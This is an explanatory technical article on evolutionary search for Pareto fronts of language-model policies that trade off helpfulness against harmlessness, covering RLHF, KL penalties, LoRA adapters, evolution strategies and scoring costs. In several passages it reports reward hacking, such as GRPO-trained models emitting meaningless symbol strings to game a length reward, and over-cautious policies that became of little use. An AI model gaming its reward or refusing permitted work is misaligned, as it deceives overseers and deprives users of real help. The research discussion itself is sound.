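# Evolutionary search for Pareto fronts of language-model policies in preference-based alignment

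## Background: one model, several conflicting preferences

Evolutionary search for Pareto fronts is a way to fit a language model to several human preferences at once, usually for helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Researchers make many versions of a model by varying its weights, score each version separately on each preferred quality, and keep the versions that no other version beats on all counts. A user's stated preference then determines which of these to run.

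The idea of optimising for several conflicting goals at once comes from engineering. In *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, Emmerich and Deutz (2018) give the example of drug design, where chemists want a potent compound that is also cheap to synthesise and has few side effects. Using this idea to balance conflicting preferences in language models is very recent. In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolved a population of small add-ons to one model, and in *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) evolved the small networks that mix several specialised models.

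### Policies, reward models and adapters

A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from probabilities that depend on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Once the weights are fixed, the model gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, a rule like this is called a policy, so two copies of one model with different weights are two policies.

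A model that has only been pretrained just continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base completes the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms. Part of that further training is preference-based fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the weights so that people like the responses better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

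RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. From these choices they train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score and so stands in for human judgement. The standard assumption links scores to choices by

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the responses y₁ and y₂. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Only differences count here: adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. A raw score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and researchers often rescale. Guo and colleagues, for instance, make their helpfulness score run from 0 to 1.

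In the last step developers change the policy so that its responses score well, while holding it near its starting point. Write π for the policy in training, π₀ for the reference policy (usually the model before this step), x for a prompt and y for a response that π generates. The goal is to find the π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ).

E stands for the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

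KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), with the sum running over all responses y.

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows quickly when π puts a lot of probability on responses that were rare under π₀. Suppose there are only two possible responses, to which π₀ gives a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.37. If the favoured response earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the average reward has gone up by 0.4. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.037 and the move is worth making; with β at 2 the penalty is 0.74 and it isn't. (People in the field speak of "KL distance", although swapping the two distributions changes the value, here to 0.51.)

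The penalty is used because a reward model is only a proxy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert lists possible results, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematics that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. He also writes that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent training recipes from the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams that omit it.

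A search over policies needs many policies, and whole copies of a large model are expensive to keep. The usual remedy is the LoRA adapter (the name is short for low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the model, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W₀ as it is and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with

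W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The trainable numbers fall from d × k to r × (d + k). For a square matrix of side 12,288, the width of GPT-3, and a rank of 4, that is about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred versions take about 354 gigabytes in all, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. This is what makes a population of policies affordable to store. Scoring them is another matter, because each candidate still has to generate its responses with the entire model.

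### What a single reward hides

RLHF as described uses a single reward, which is a problem when preferences conflict. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, give the example of the prompt "Help me to lower my taxes". Advice on tax evasion would be helpful but illegal, while advice to move to a country with lower taxes would be harmless but useless to most people. *Safe RLHF* (2023) includes a starker example, with two responses to a question about how to become a serial killer. The fuller and better organised response ranks higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness. An annotator who has to choose one overall winner must decide which quality matters more, and the training data records only the final choice. For this reason, *Safe RLHF* had annotators rank the two qualities separately.

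The conflict appeared early in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness so far that they were of little use. This was partly because the models learned from the data what to avoid, but the data contained no examples of a really good response to a harmful request. The team partly fixed the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts in training, which implicitly changed the relative weight of the two objectives.

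Pooling both kinds of judgement in one reward model can also reduce its performance. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for a mixture of the two. The mixed model did not consistently come close to the specialised models' performance, which suggests that the two objectives interfere with each other in training. However, the models with harmlessness training did better on adversarial tests that penalise responses that look helpful but are imprecise, so the objectives are not entirely opposed.

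Keeping the reward models separate and averaging their scores afterwards does not solve the problem either. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that in any weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a serious violation on another, and the total does not show which value was compromised. Five invented policies illustrate this, each with an average score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, over the same prompts.

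| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A and D have the same average, so a developer who saw only the last column could not tell a very helpful policy with weak safeguards from a very cautious one that seldom helps. C has the highest average by a hundredth of a point, but whether anyone should choose it depends on how much harm they will accept in exchange for help, which the average does not show.

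Bao and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward works for requests with little conflict in them. In a pilot, they gave 91 synthetic prompts to four models, and only 13.7% of the 364 responses recognised the conflict, disagreement or ambiguity in the prompt and dealt with it suitably. The pilot did not compare models with different kinds of reward, so it doesn't show how much of that failure comes from averaging, but the arithmetic in the table does not depend on the pilot's results.

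### Dominance and the Pareto front

An objective is one quality to maximise, measured as a policy's average score over prompts. A policy's objective vector is simply the list of its scores, so that of C is (0.80, 0.42). (An objective is itself an average, and a policy with a good score for harmlessness may still fail badly on a few prompts.)

Some vectors can be compared without deciding which objective matters more. Candidate X dominates candidate Y if X is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Emmerich and Deutz define dominance for quantities to minimise, such as costs; for scores, where higher is better, the inequalities are reversed. Among the five candidates, B dominates E because B scores 0.55 on both objectives and E scores 0.50. Whatever weights a user gives the two objectives, B's weighted sum is 0.05 higher. B and E are the only pair in which one candidate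 dominates the other. In the order A, C, B, D, each candidate is less helpful and more harmless than the one before.

The Pareto front consists of the scores of the policies that no other available policy dominates, here those of A, B, C and D. Finding a new policy can change the front. A sixth policy at (0.82, 0.60), for example, would dominate B, C and E, and the front would shrink to A, D and the new policy. Nobody can try every setting of a language model's weights, so a search finds only an approximation of the true front, and a candidate's place on that approximation is provisional.

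To choose among the four candidates, a user states how much each objective matters with a preference vector, which has one non-negative weight per objective, and the weights sum to one. The vector (0.8, 0.2) gives helpfulness four times as much weight as harmlessness. Combining several scores into one number is called scalarisation. The simplest method is a weighted sum, which with these weights gives A 0.78, C 0.72, B 0.55 and D 0.42. With the weights reversed, D gets 0.78 and A gets 0.42. Other formulas can rank the same candidates differently.

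### Choosing before training or after it

A user can state preferences before or after the optimisation. Emmerich and Deutz call these approaches a priori and a posteriori, and mention a third, interactive approach, in which the user gives feedback during the search.

The a priori approach carries over to RLHF almost unchanged. Developers fix a preference vector w, replace the single reward with the weighted sum w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y), keep the KL penalty, and train as before. This method, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), needs a new training run for each weighting. Developers can also state preferences in advance as thresholds. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximises one objective while keeping the others above their thresholds. Among the five candidates, requiring at least 0.40 on harmlessness and then maximising helpfulness selects C; raising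 the requirement to 0.50 selects B. A threshold answers the objection about compensation, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for falling below it, but somebody still has to know the right threshold beforehand.

In the a posteriori approach, developers compute a whole front without setting any preference weights, and a policy is chosen from it later. Kong and colleagues evolve the front once. When a user states a preference, a formula selects the stored policy that best fits it, with no retraining.

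The distinction between a priori and a posteriori methods is less clear for language models than in textbooks. Some methods train one model per objective and, at the time of use, blend the models' weights in proportion to the preference vector, which also spares the user a new training run. Mukherjee and colleagues still count these methods as a priori, because they cannot produce a policy until somebody supplies the preference weights, and that person has not seen the available trade-offs. This classification seems right, because people find it hard to say in the abstract whether they want a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 on helpfulness, and easier to choose between two policies with known scores. A posteriori methods also need not be evolutionary. Mukherjee and colleagues use gradient-based training to jointly train a small set of policies that covers the front.

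Choosing afterwards requires developers to produce and score many policies, most of which no given user will ever run. Kong and colleagues describe the efficiency of population methods on large language models as a prohibitive bottleneck, which they try to overcome with their design. For a developer with one known and stable preference, a single training run is probably better. The case for a front depends on preferences that differ between users or that nobody can state in advance.

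### The procedure in four steps

An evolutionary search builds its front by repeating three steps. It first generates new candidate policies, either by randomly changing the weights of existing ones, often only the adapter weights, or by combining the weights of two parents. It then has each candidate respond to a sample of prompts and averages the scores from each reward model separately, which gives each candidate an objective vector. Finally, it discards dominated candidates and, if too many remain, favours those that keep the set spread out, using a measure such as crowding distance or hypervolume. The survivors become the parents of the next round, and the cycle repeats for as many generations as the budget allows. After the search, when a user states a preference vector, the system returns the member of the final set that fits it best.

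Evolutionary algorithms vary, score and select a population. An evolution strategy is one type: it adds random noise to the weights, scores the results and moves the weights towards the noise that scored well. Genetic algorithms are another type, and they typically recombine parents. People often call any evolutionary algorithm an "evolution strategy". Guo and colleagues distinguish the terms and build EvoPref on a genetic algorithm. Kong and colleagues shorten their system's name to "ES", the standard abbreviation for evolution strategy, although it too recombines and mutates parents like a genetic algorithm.

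## Generating candidate policies by changing weights at random

The simplest way to generate new policies for an evolutionary search is to add a small random number to each weight of a model. The resulting policy is slightly different and usually about as good as the original or a little worse. An evolution strategy (ES) can still make progress from such policies because it compares many of them at once. Nearly all the research on random weight changes in large language models concerns ES with a single reward, so work on searching for a Pareto front has to draw on results from that setting.

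### One step of an evolution strategy

Write θ for all the weights of the current model, which serves as the centre of the search. The program draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, each with one entry per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies each list by a small noise scale σ and adds the result to θ, which gives N perturbed models. Every perturbed model responds to the same batch of prompts, and Rₙ is the average reward of model n. The program turns these rewards into z-scores, so that only their standing within the population counts:

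Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R).

Then it moves the centre:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙ εₙ,

where α is the learning rate and the sum runs over the population. Noise that led to an above-average reward is added to the weights, and noise that led to a below-average one is subtracted. The program never computes a gradient, so any procedure that turns responses into a number can serve as the reward.

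An invented example has a model with two weights and a population of three. The noise lists are (1.0, −0.5), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.1), and the perturbed models receive rewards of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.56. The mean reward is 0.56 and the standard deviation is about 0.049, so the z-scores are 1.22, −1.22 and 0. With α at 0.05, the first weight rises by 0.037 and the second falls by 0.022. The third model doesn't affect the step because its reward equals the mean.

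Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the quantity that such steps increase on average. It is

F(θ) = E[ R(θ + σε) ],

the mean reward of all the models that noise of scale σ can produce around the centre. A centre with a high reward but poor neighbours therefore scores badly, which matters for the argument about reward hacking below.

### Results on large language models

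Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this method to all the weights of models with up to eight billion weights. (They revised the paper in 2026; the figures here come from the 2025 version.) Earlier work on evolution strategies had stopped at a few million weights. To save memory, their program stores only the random seed for each list of noise values and regenerates the values when it needs them. It adds the noise one layer at a time and subtracts it afterwards. The perturbed models always pick the most probable next token, so any difference in reward comes from the weights, not from random sampling.

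Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. They trained seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. ES used a population of 30 and the same σ and α throughout. They compared it with two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and the newer group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO draws several responses to each prompt from one policy, compares their rewards, and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. All methods evaluated the same number of training samples. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points with ES, 17.9 with PPO and about 21 with GRPO. The accuracy of the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES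 but never passed 0.5% with PPO or GRPO.

A later comparison weakens this result. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES code against a different implementation of GRPO, on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Both groups trained these two models on Countdown:

| Model | Results from | ES accuracy (%) | GRPO accuracy (%) |
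|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The GRPO figures differ far more than the ES figures, though the numbers are only roughly comparable because Abdi and colleagues report the peak on validation data. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings per model for each reinforcement learning method, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that their GRPO runs were weak. ES seems competitive with GRPO on tasks of this kind, but the claim that it has a large advantage looks doubtful.

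Qiu and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to alignment because it effectively has two objectives, a high reward and a low KL divergence from the original model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer briefly, with a reward based on the difference in length between its response and the shortest correct one. Over four runs each, one ES setting reached a reward of 0.919 at a divergence of 0.81, while the best GRPO setting reached 0.911 at 1.59. A more conservative ES setting reached 0.889 at 0.27. With no KL penalty or a very small one, models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. The team saw no such behaviour under ES, even though its reward had no KL penalty.

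They think reward hacking did not occur mainly because ES rewards whole neighbourhoods of models, and a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward is unlikely to have neighbours that all exploit it too. Their results show that the hacking did not occur, but not why. The experiment is also tiny, with two training prompts and eight test prompts. They describe the best trade-offs as a Pareto front, but they assembled it from models saved in many separate runs with different settings.

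### Why thirty candidates can be enough

Before this work, researchers used populations of 10,000 or more for networks a thousand times smaller. A simple calculation shows why a population of 30 seems far too small. Suppose the reward rises steadily along one direction in weight space, all other directions have no effect on it, and the scores are free of noise. An ES step then moves the centre by about α in the useful direction and by about α√(d/N) in random ones, where d is the number of weights and N is the population size. With four billion weights and a population of 30, the random movement is about 11,500 times the useful movement.

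*Hyper-ES* (2026) treats changing weights at random as a basic defect because random perturbations are almost at right angles to the best direction, populations cannot grow in step with the number of weights, and repeated steps carry the model far from its pretrained state. The opposing view is that random movement does little harm because the reward curves sharply along a few directions and is nearly flat along the rest, an idea called the low-dimensional-curvature hypothesis. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in language-model fine-tuning, with a few directions accounting for most of the improvement in reward.

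An older result points to a similar conclusion. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) showed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning can work about as well when it varies only a small number of random combinations of weights as when it varies every weight. Their result is about how few numbers training needs to change, whereas the curvature hypothesis is about how little damage results from changing all the others.

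*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) uses the hypothesis to predict how population size affects the gain in reward. A larger population averages out more of the random movement, but once the remaining movement is too small for curvature to lower the reward, adding candidates should bring no further gain. To test this on a model learning Sudoku, the researchers drew 30 separate updates for each population size at each of several stages of training. The gain rose with population size and then levelled off, as predicted.

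*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) models the irrelevant part of an ES run as a random walk, in which the squared distance from the starting point after T steps is α²dT/N. For a run with four billion weights (d), α at 0.00075 and a population (N) of 30, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO reached similar accuracy but moved only 1.00 and 1.84. Nearly all of the distance that ES travels is therefore a by-product of the noise, and the model still works at the end of the run.

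Ba and colleagues then reset the weights that ES had moved by no more than 0.0015, which made up between 78% and 93% of the changed weights in their four models. Accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable. They also found that larger models need fewer candidates. Going from 64 candidates to 16 lowered training reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion weights and by 0.003 for one with three billion.

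*Hyper-ES* seems to describe the geometry correctly but to be too pessimistic about its consequences, at least for runs of a few hundred steps. However, the random walk never stops, so longer runs may reach regions where the landscape is no longer flat.

A population can also be too small when each response is scored only as pass or fail, because all the perturbed models may earn the same reward, which gives no information about how to update the weights. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes scoring 200 pairs of perturbed models on 16 prompts before training to estimate q, the probability that a perturbation gives no usable signal. The population size N is then the smallest for which qᴺ is at most 0.05, which is 29 if q is 0.9 and 59 if q is 0.95. Reward models for helpfulness or harmlessness give graded scores, so exact ties should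 be much rarer with them.

### Searching a smaller space

If only a few directions matter, a search could vary only those. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a LoRA adapter. It first trains the adapter briefly to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then applies a singular value decomposition to each of the adapter's two matrices, rewriting the matrix as a rotation, a stretch along a few axes and another rotation. The singular values are the amounts of stretch. ESSA freezes the rotations and searches only over the singular values. With rank 8 and adapters on four matrices in each layer, this leaves 64 numbers per layer, or about 1,800 for a model with seven billion weights.

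A more elaborate ES becomes practical in such a small space. ESSA uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation), which also uses the ranking of the candidates to adjust how widely it spreads the noise and which weights it varies together. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ESSA reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for GRPO on a full adapter and 87.0% for GRPO on all the weights. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 55.5%, about level with PPO on an adapter (55.9%) but far below GRPO on all the weights (69.2%). The small space evidently limits what the search can find on some tasks.

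The optimiser mattered as well as the search space. When Korotyshova and colleagues ran GRPO over the same singular values, it reached at most 51% on a harder mathematics test, where ESSA reached 72%. CMA-ES was not essential, since a plain ES was slower but finished with a slightly higher score on GSM8K. The team also tuned models on two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and report that ESSA matched or beat GRPO applied to an adapter. In each case a reward model supplied one overall score, so these tests did not measure trade-offs between objectives.

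In *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models*, Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025) narrow the search by using earlier weight changes to choose the noise. At each step, their method, ZOPrO, scores one model with the noise added and one with it subtracted, then moves in proportion to the difference. This is an ES with a population of one mirrored pair. They had observed that in ordinary preference training, each round's change to the policy resembles the previous round's and is nearly at right angles to the change in the reward model, which they retrain as they go. ZOPrO therefore begins each round with noise close to the last round's policy change, gradually shifts to fresh noise, and removes from the fresh noise any component along the reward model's change.

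That last measure can help only a little. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so removing one dimension barely changes the noise. Any benefit must come mainly from reusing the previous direction. Galatolo and colleagues tested ZOPrO on summarisation, translation and conversation. They report steadily rising rewards and lower memory use than gradient methods, but acknowledge in their abstract that ZOPrO falls short of some leading methods.

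Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness depend on learned reward models. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a variant of ES that gives more weight to problems that few perturbed models solve. They report gains over plain ES on mathematics and code, and also on instruction tuning, which is another case that uses a learned reward model.

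### Coverage and forgetting

As a side effect, ES produces models that keep a wider range of responses than models trained with reinforcement learning, which makes them more useful as candidates. This range is measured with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics with models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two responses and led by more as k grew. For the Qwen2.5 models, the untrained base model overtook the one trained with reinforcement learning at large enough k, but never the one trained with ES. Several of these researchers also worked on *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, but independent results from Ba and colleagues support the finding. On their harder mathematics tests, GRPO raised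 single-response accuracy from 47.7% to 52.9% and ES raised it only to 49.9%, but with 32 responses ES led by 78.9% to 78.0%. This advantage is small and comes with lower single-response accuracy than GRPO achieves. In one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, ES slightly reduced single-response accuracy, from 60.1% to 59.6%.

Wide coverage is a property of one policy's responses, so it doesn't supply the different policies that a front needs. It may also be undesirable for harmlessness, because a developer worried about harm needs all 32 sampled responses to be acceptable, while a mathematician needs only one good one.

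The other side effect is forgetting, and the studies disagree about it. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning that was not part of the training. Under ES, the model made almost all its gains on Countdown in about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed level. They attribute the forgetting to ES changing the weights much more than GRPO does. They used one model, one training task and one test of older abilities, and they acknowledge that relying on a single test is a limitation.

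Hoy and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on four tasks in a row. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. With 300 steps per task, the model trained with ES lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks, but with 100 steps it retained about as much as one trained with GRPO. ES also changed the model's behaviour more on tasks outside the current training, although the size of this effect varied a lot between random seeds.

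Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier reports to overfitting on small training sets. Their own ES models moved over 40 times as far as the GRPO models and generally kept their performance on other tasks. However, the evidence for ES is strongest on pass@32, the kind of measure on which it does well anyway. On the four non-mathematical tests in their harder setting, ES scored 89.3% on pass@32, compared with 89.6% for the base model and 89.0% for GRPO, but it improved less than GRPO on single responses.

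Together, these studies suggest that ES can cause forgetting and that long runs on few examples make it worse. A search with several objectives can miss this forgetting because the objective vector includes only what someone chose to score. A policy that gains on helpfulness and harmlessness but loses some general knowledge looks like an improvement unless general knowledge, or the KL divergence from the original model, is also scored.

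### From one model to a front

At each step, an ordinary ES uses its perturbed models only to update the centre and then discards them, so a run that scores thousands of models returns just one. Suppose the three perturbed models in the earlier example were scored separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, at (0.62, 0.40), (0.50, 0.46) and (0.56, 0.52). The third dominates the second, but neither the first nor the third dominates the other. The population therefore contained two different trade-offs, which the step merged into one new centre.

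The simplest remedy is to run the whole search once for each of several preference vectors. Each run ends with a properly trained policy, and the runs can proceed in parallel. The total compute grows with the number of vectors, as in MORLHF.

Keeping the perturbed models as candidates takes much less compute, since the program has already scored them. It also takes little storage, because a centre and a seed fully describe each model. *Neural Thickets* reports that models good at various tasks are common near pretrained weights, which is somewhat encouraging. But these candidates are noisier than the centre. With the settings of Qiu and colleagues, a perturbed model lies about 11 times as far from the old centre as the new centre does, because the update averages 30 noise samples and a perturbed model carries one in full. If the damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance,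 as it does for small movements, it is about 120 times as large. The candidates also cluster around a centre that is moving towards one weighting, so they will probably cover only a short stretch of the front.

The remaining option is to keep several centres at once and perturb each one to produce new models. Each centre can belong to a fixed preference vector, or the centres can be the best candidates found so far, which makes the method a genetic algorithm.

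### Reusing one population for every weighting

Searches for different preference vectors seem to call for separate populations, but they can share the first one. Let Rₙₖ be the score of perturbed model n on objective k, and let w be a preference vector. The reward of model n under w is the weighted sum Σₖ wₖRₙₖ. Suppose for now that the program normalises rewards only by subtracting the population mean. The direction of the update for w is then

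g(w) = (1/N) Σₙ [ Σₖ wₖRₙₖ − Σₖ wₖR̄ₖ ] εₙ,

where R̄ₖ is the mean score on objective k. Changing the order of the two sums gives

g(w) = Σₖ wₖgₖ, with gₖ = (1/N) Σₙ (Rₙₖ − R̄ₖ) εₙ.

Each gₖ is the update for objective k alone, and it doesn't depend on w. With two objectives, estimating g₁ and g₂ is therefore enough to compute any weighted sum of them without generating another response.

In the example, the update for helpfulness is (0.036, −0.022) and the update for harmlessness is (−0.016, 0.032). A user with the preference vector (0.8, 0.2) gets 0.8 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, which is (0.026, −0.011). For a user with (0.2, 0.8), the result is (−0.006, 0.021). Both results use the same three scored models, but the first weight increases for one user and decreases for the other.

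Z-scores also divide by a standard deviation that depends on w, but this is a single positive number for the whole population, so it changes the length of the step and not its direction. The formula does not hold for rankings, as used in CMA-ES, because ranking candidates by a weighted sum of scores is different from taking a weighted sum of their rankings on each score. A program would then have to compute each update separately, but it could still use the stored scores and seeds.

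Sharing ends after this first step because the scores come from models perturbed around the original centre, and each preference vector now has its own centre. The program therefore has to perturb and score models around each new centre. It could continue with the old estimates for a few steps, but the error would grow as the centres move apart. Sharing saves little overall. With five preference vectors, 100 steps and a population of 30, the program has to score 14,880 models instead of 15,000.

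### Mutation and crossover

Genetic algorithms handle several centres more naturally because they keep a population of parents and never average it into one model. They make new candidates by mutation and crossover, and EvoPref applies both to adapters.

Mutation adds noise to one parent, as an ES does to its centre, but selection then keeps or discards the child as a whole. A small random mutation improves both helpfulness and harmlessness with probability (180° − φ)/360°, where φ is the angle between the direction that most improves helpfulness and the direction that most improves harmlessness. If the two directions are at right angles, one mutation in four improves both. If they conflict strongly, at 150°, one in twelve improves both, one in twelve makes both worse, and the other ten improve one objective at the other's expense. When objectives conflict, mutation therefore spreads a population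 along the front quite easily, but pushing the front outwards is harder because improvements on both objectives are rare, and very small because most of the noise affects neither objective.

Crossover builds a child from the weights of two parents, by taking each weight from one parent or the other or by blending them. If one parent has become more helpful and the other more harmless, an equal blend should have roughly half of each gain, as long as the changes are small. Crossover therefore fills gaps between known policies, while mutation can reach policies that no mixture of the parents could produce.

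Blending works only if the models between two parents are good. Hoy and colleagues provide some evidence that they are. When they blended an ES model with a GRPO model in various proportions, accuracy changed smoothly and was often as high as either model's. But both models came from the same base model and had learned the same tasks, and blending is harder when the parents were trained towards conflicting objectives.

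Adapters bring a complication of their own. An adapter changes the model by the product BA, and many pairs of matrices have the same product, since doubling B and halving A changes nothing. Averaging the factors of two parents gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁),

and the last two terms combine halves of different adapters that never worked together. Averaging the products avoids this, but the child may then need twice the rank. Parents that descend from one recent ancestor should suffer less, because their factors are still nearly the same.

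Few studies have tested genetic algorithms at this scale. Qiu and colleagues cite encouraging results with mutation alone on networks of up to about four million weights. They also cite a 2024 study in which a genetic algorithm fine-tuned about 9.5 million weights of a transformer encoder (a type of language model that analyses text) but did worse than an ordinary gradient-based optimiser.

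## Scoring candidates with several reward models: cost, noise and proxy error

Mutation and crossover take little of the computation in an evolutionary search. Most of it goes to scoring the candidates they produce. Selection relies entirely on those scores, which contain random error and may also fail to reflect what people want.

### From responses to comparable scores

Each candidate gets one average score per reward model, and these averages need a common scale because scorers use different units. EvoPref, for example, combines a continuous rating, a safe-or-unsafe label and the share of correct answers to fixed questions.

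The simplest method of putting reward scores on a common scale is to subtract the lowest possible score and divide by the range, but this requires knowing the range in advance. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, avoid this in one part of a gradient-based method by using a smoothed rank, roughly the share of the batch that a response beats. Their fronts hardly changed when they used the range instead, so the main advantage of ranks is convenience.

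Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the policies' average scores does not affect dominance, because it preserves their order. However, the program has to average first, because transforming the individual scores can change which policy has the higher average. Suppose one policy earns raw scores of 6 and −2 on two prompts and another earns 1 on both, so the first leads by 2 to 1 on average. If the program first maps each score to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), the averages become 0.56 and 0.73, and the second policy leads.

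Weighted sums depend on the scale of each reward. Among the five invented policies in the background section, C had the highest unweighted average. Doubling all the helpfulness scores puts A first, and doubling all the harmlessness scores puts D first. A preference vector of (0.5, 0.5) therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies the scale of each reward. Lee and colleagues point out that when rewards have different scales, the one that varies most determines which of two responses wins.

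Hypervolume is the volume of objective space that a set of candidates dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives it is an area. Stretching one axis, along with the reference point, multiplies every area by the same factor, so comparisons between areas stay the same, but a nonlinear transformation can change them. For the four policies on the front, measured from (0, 0), removing B reduces the area by 0.0325 and removing C reduces it by 0.030, so B is slightly more valuable. After squaring the helpfulness scores, the reductions are 0.028 for B and 0.041 for C, so C is more valuable.

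The reference point affects the ends of the front. Moving it to −0.1 on both objectives, the value Kong and colleagues use, raises A's contribution from 0.030 to 0.040 and leaves B's and C's unchanged. Lee and colleagues place theirs slightly below the worst score of any method in the comparison, so adding one weak method can change every hypervolume. Because papers choose different reference points, their hypervolumes are not comparable.

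### What a search costs

Take a population of 32 candidates, 50 generations and 256 prompts per generation, which are EvoPref's settings. The search has to generate

32 × 50 × 256 = 409,600 responses

before any further tests. In EvoPref, the 100 fixed questions per candidate add another 160,000 answers. If each of the 409,600 responses ran to EvoPref's limit of 512 tokens, the policies would generate 210 million tokens. At an assumed speed of 1,000 tokens per second, that would take one graphics processor about 58 hours.

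Two reward models would have to produce 819,200 ratings, but a rating takes much less computation than a response. A reward model reads a finished response in one pass, whereas a policy needs a pass for every token it generates. Reward models can also be smaller. Lee and colleagues trained a policy with seven billion weights, and their reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness were built on GPT-2 large, which has under a billion. Adding an objective therefore takes little computation compared with adding candidates, generations or prompts.

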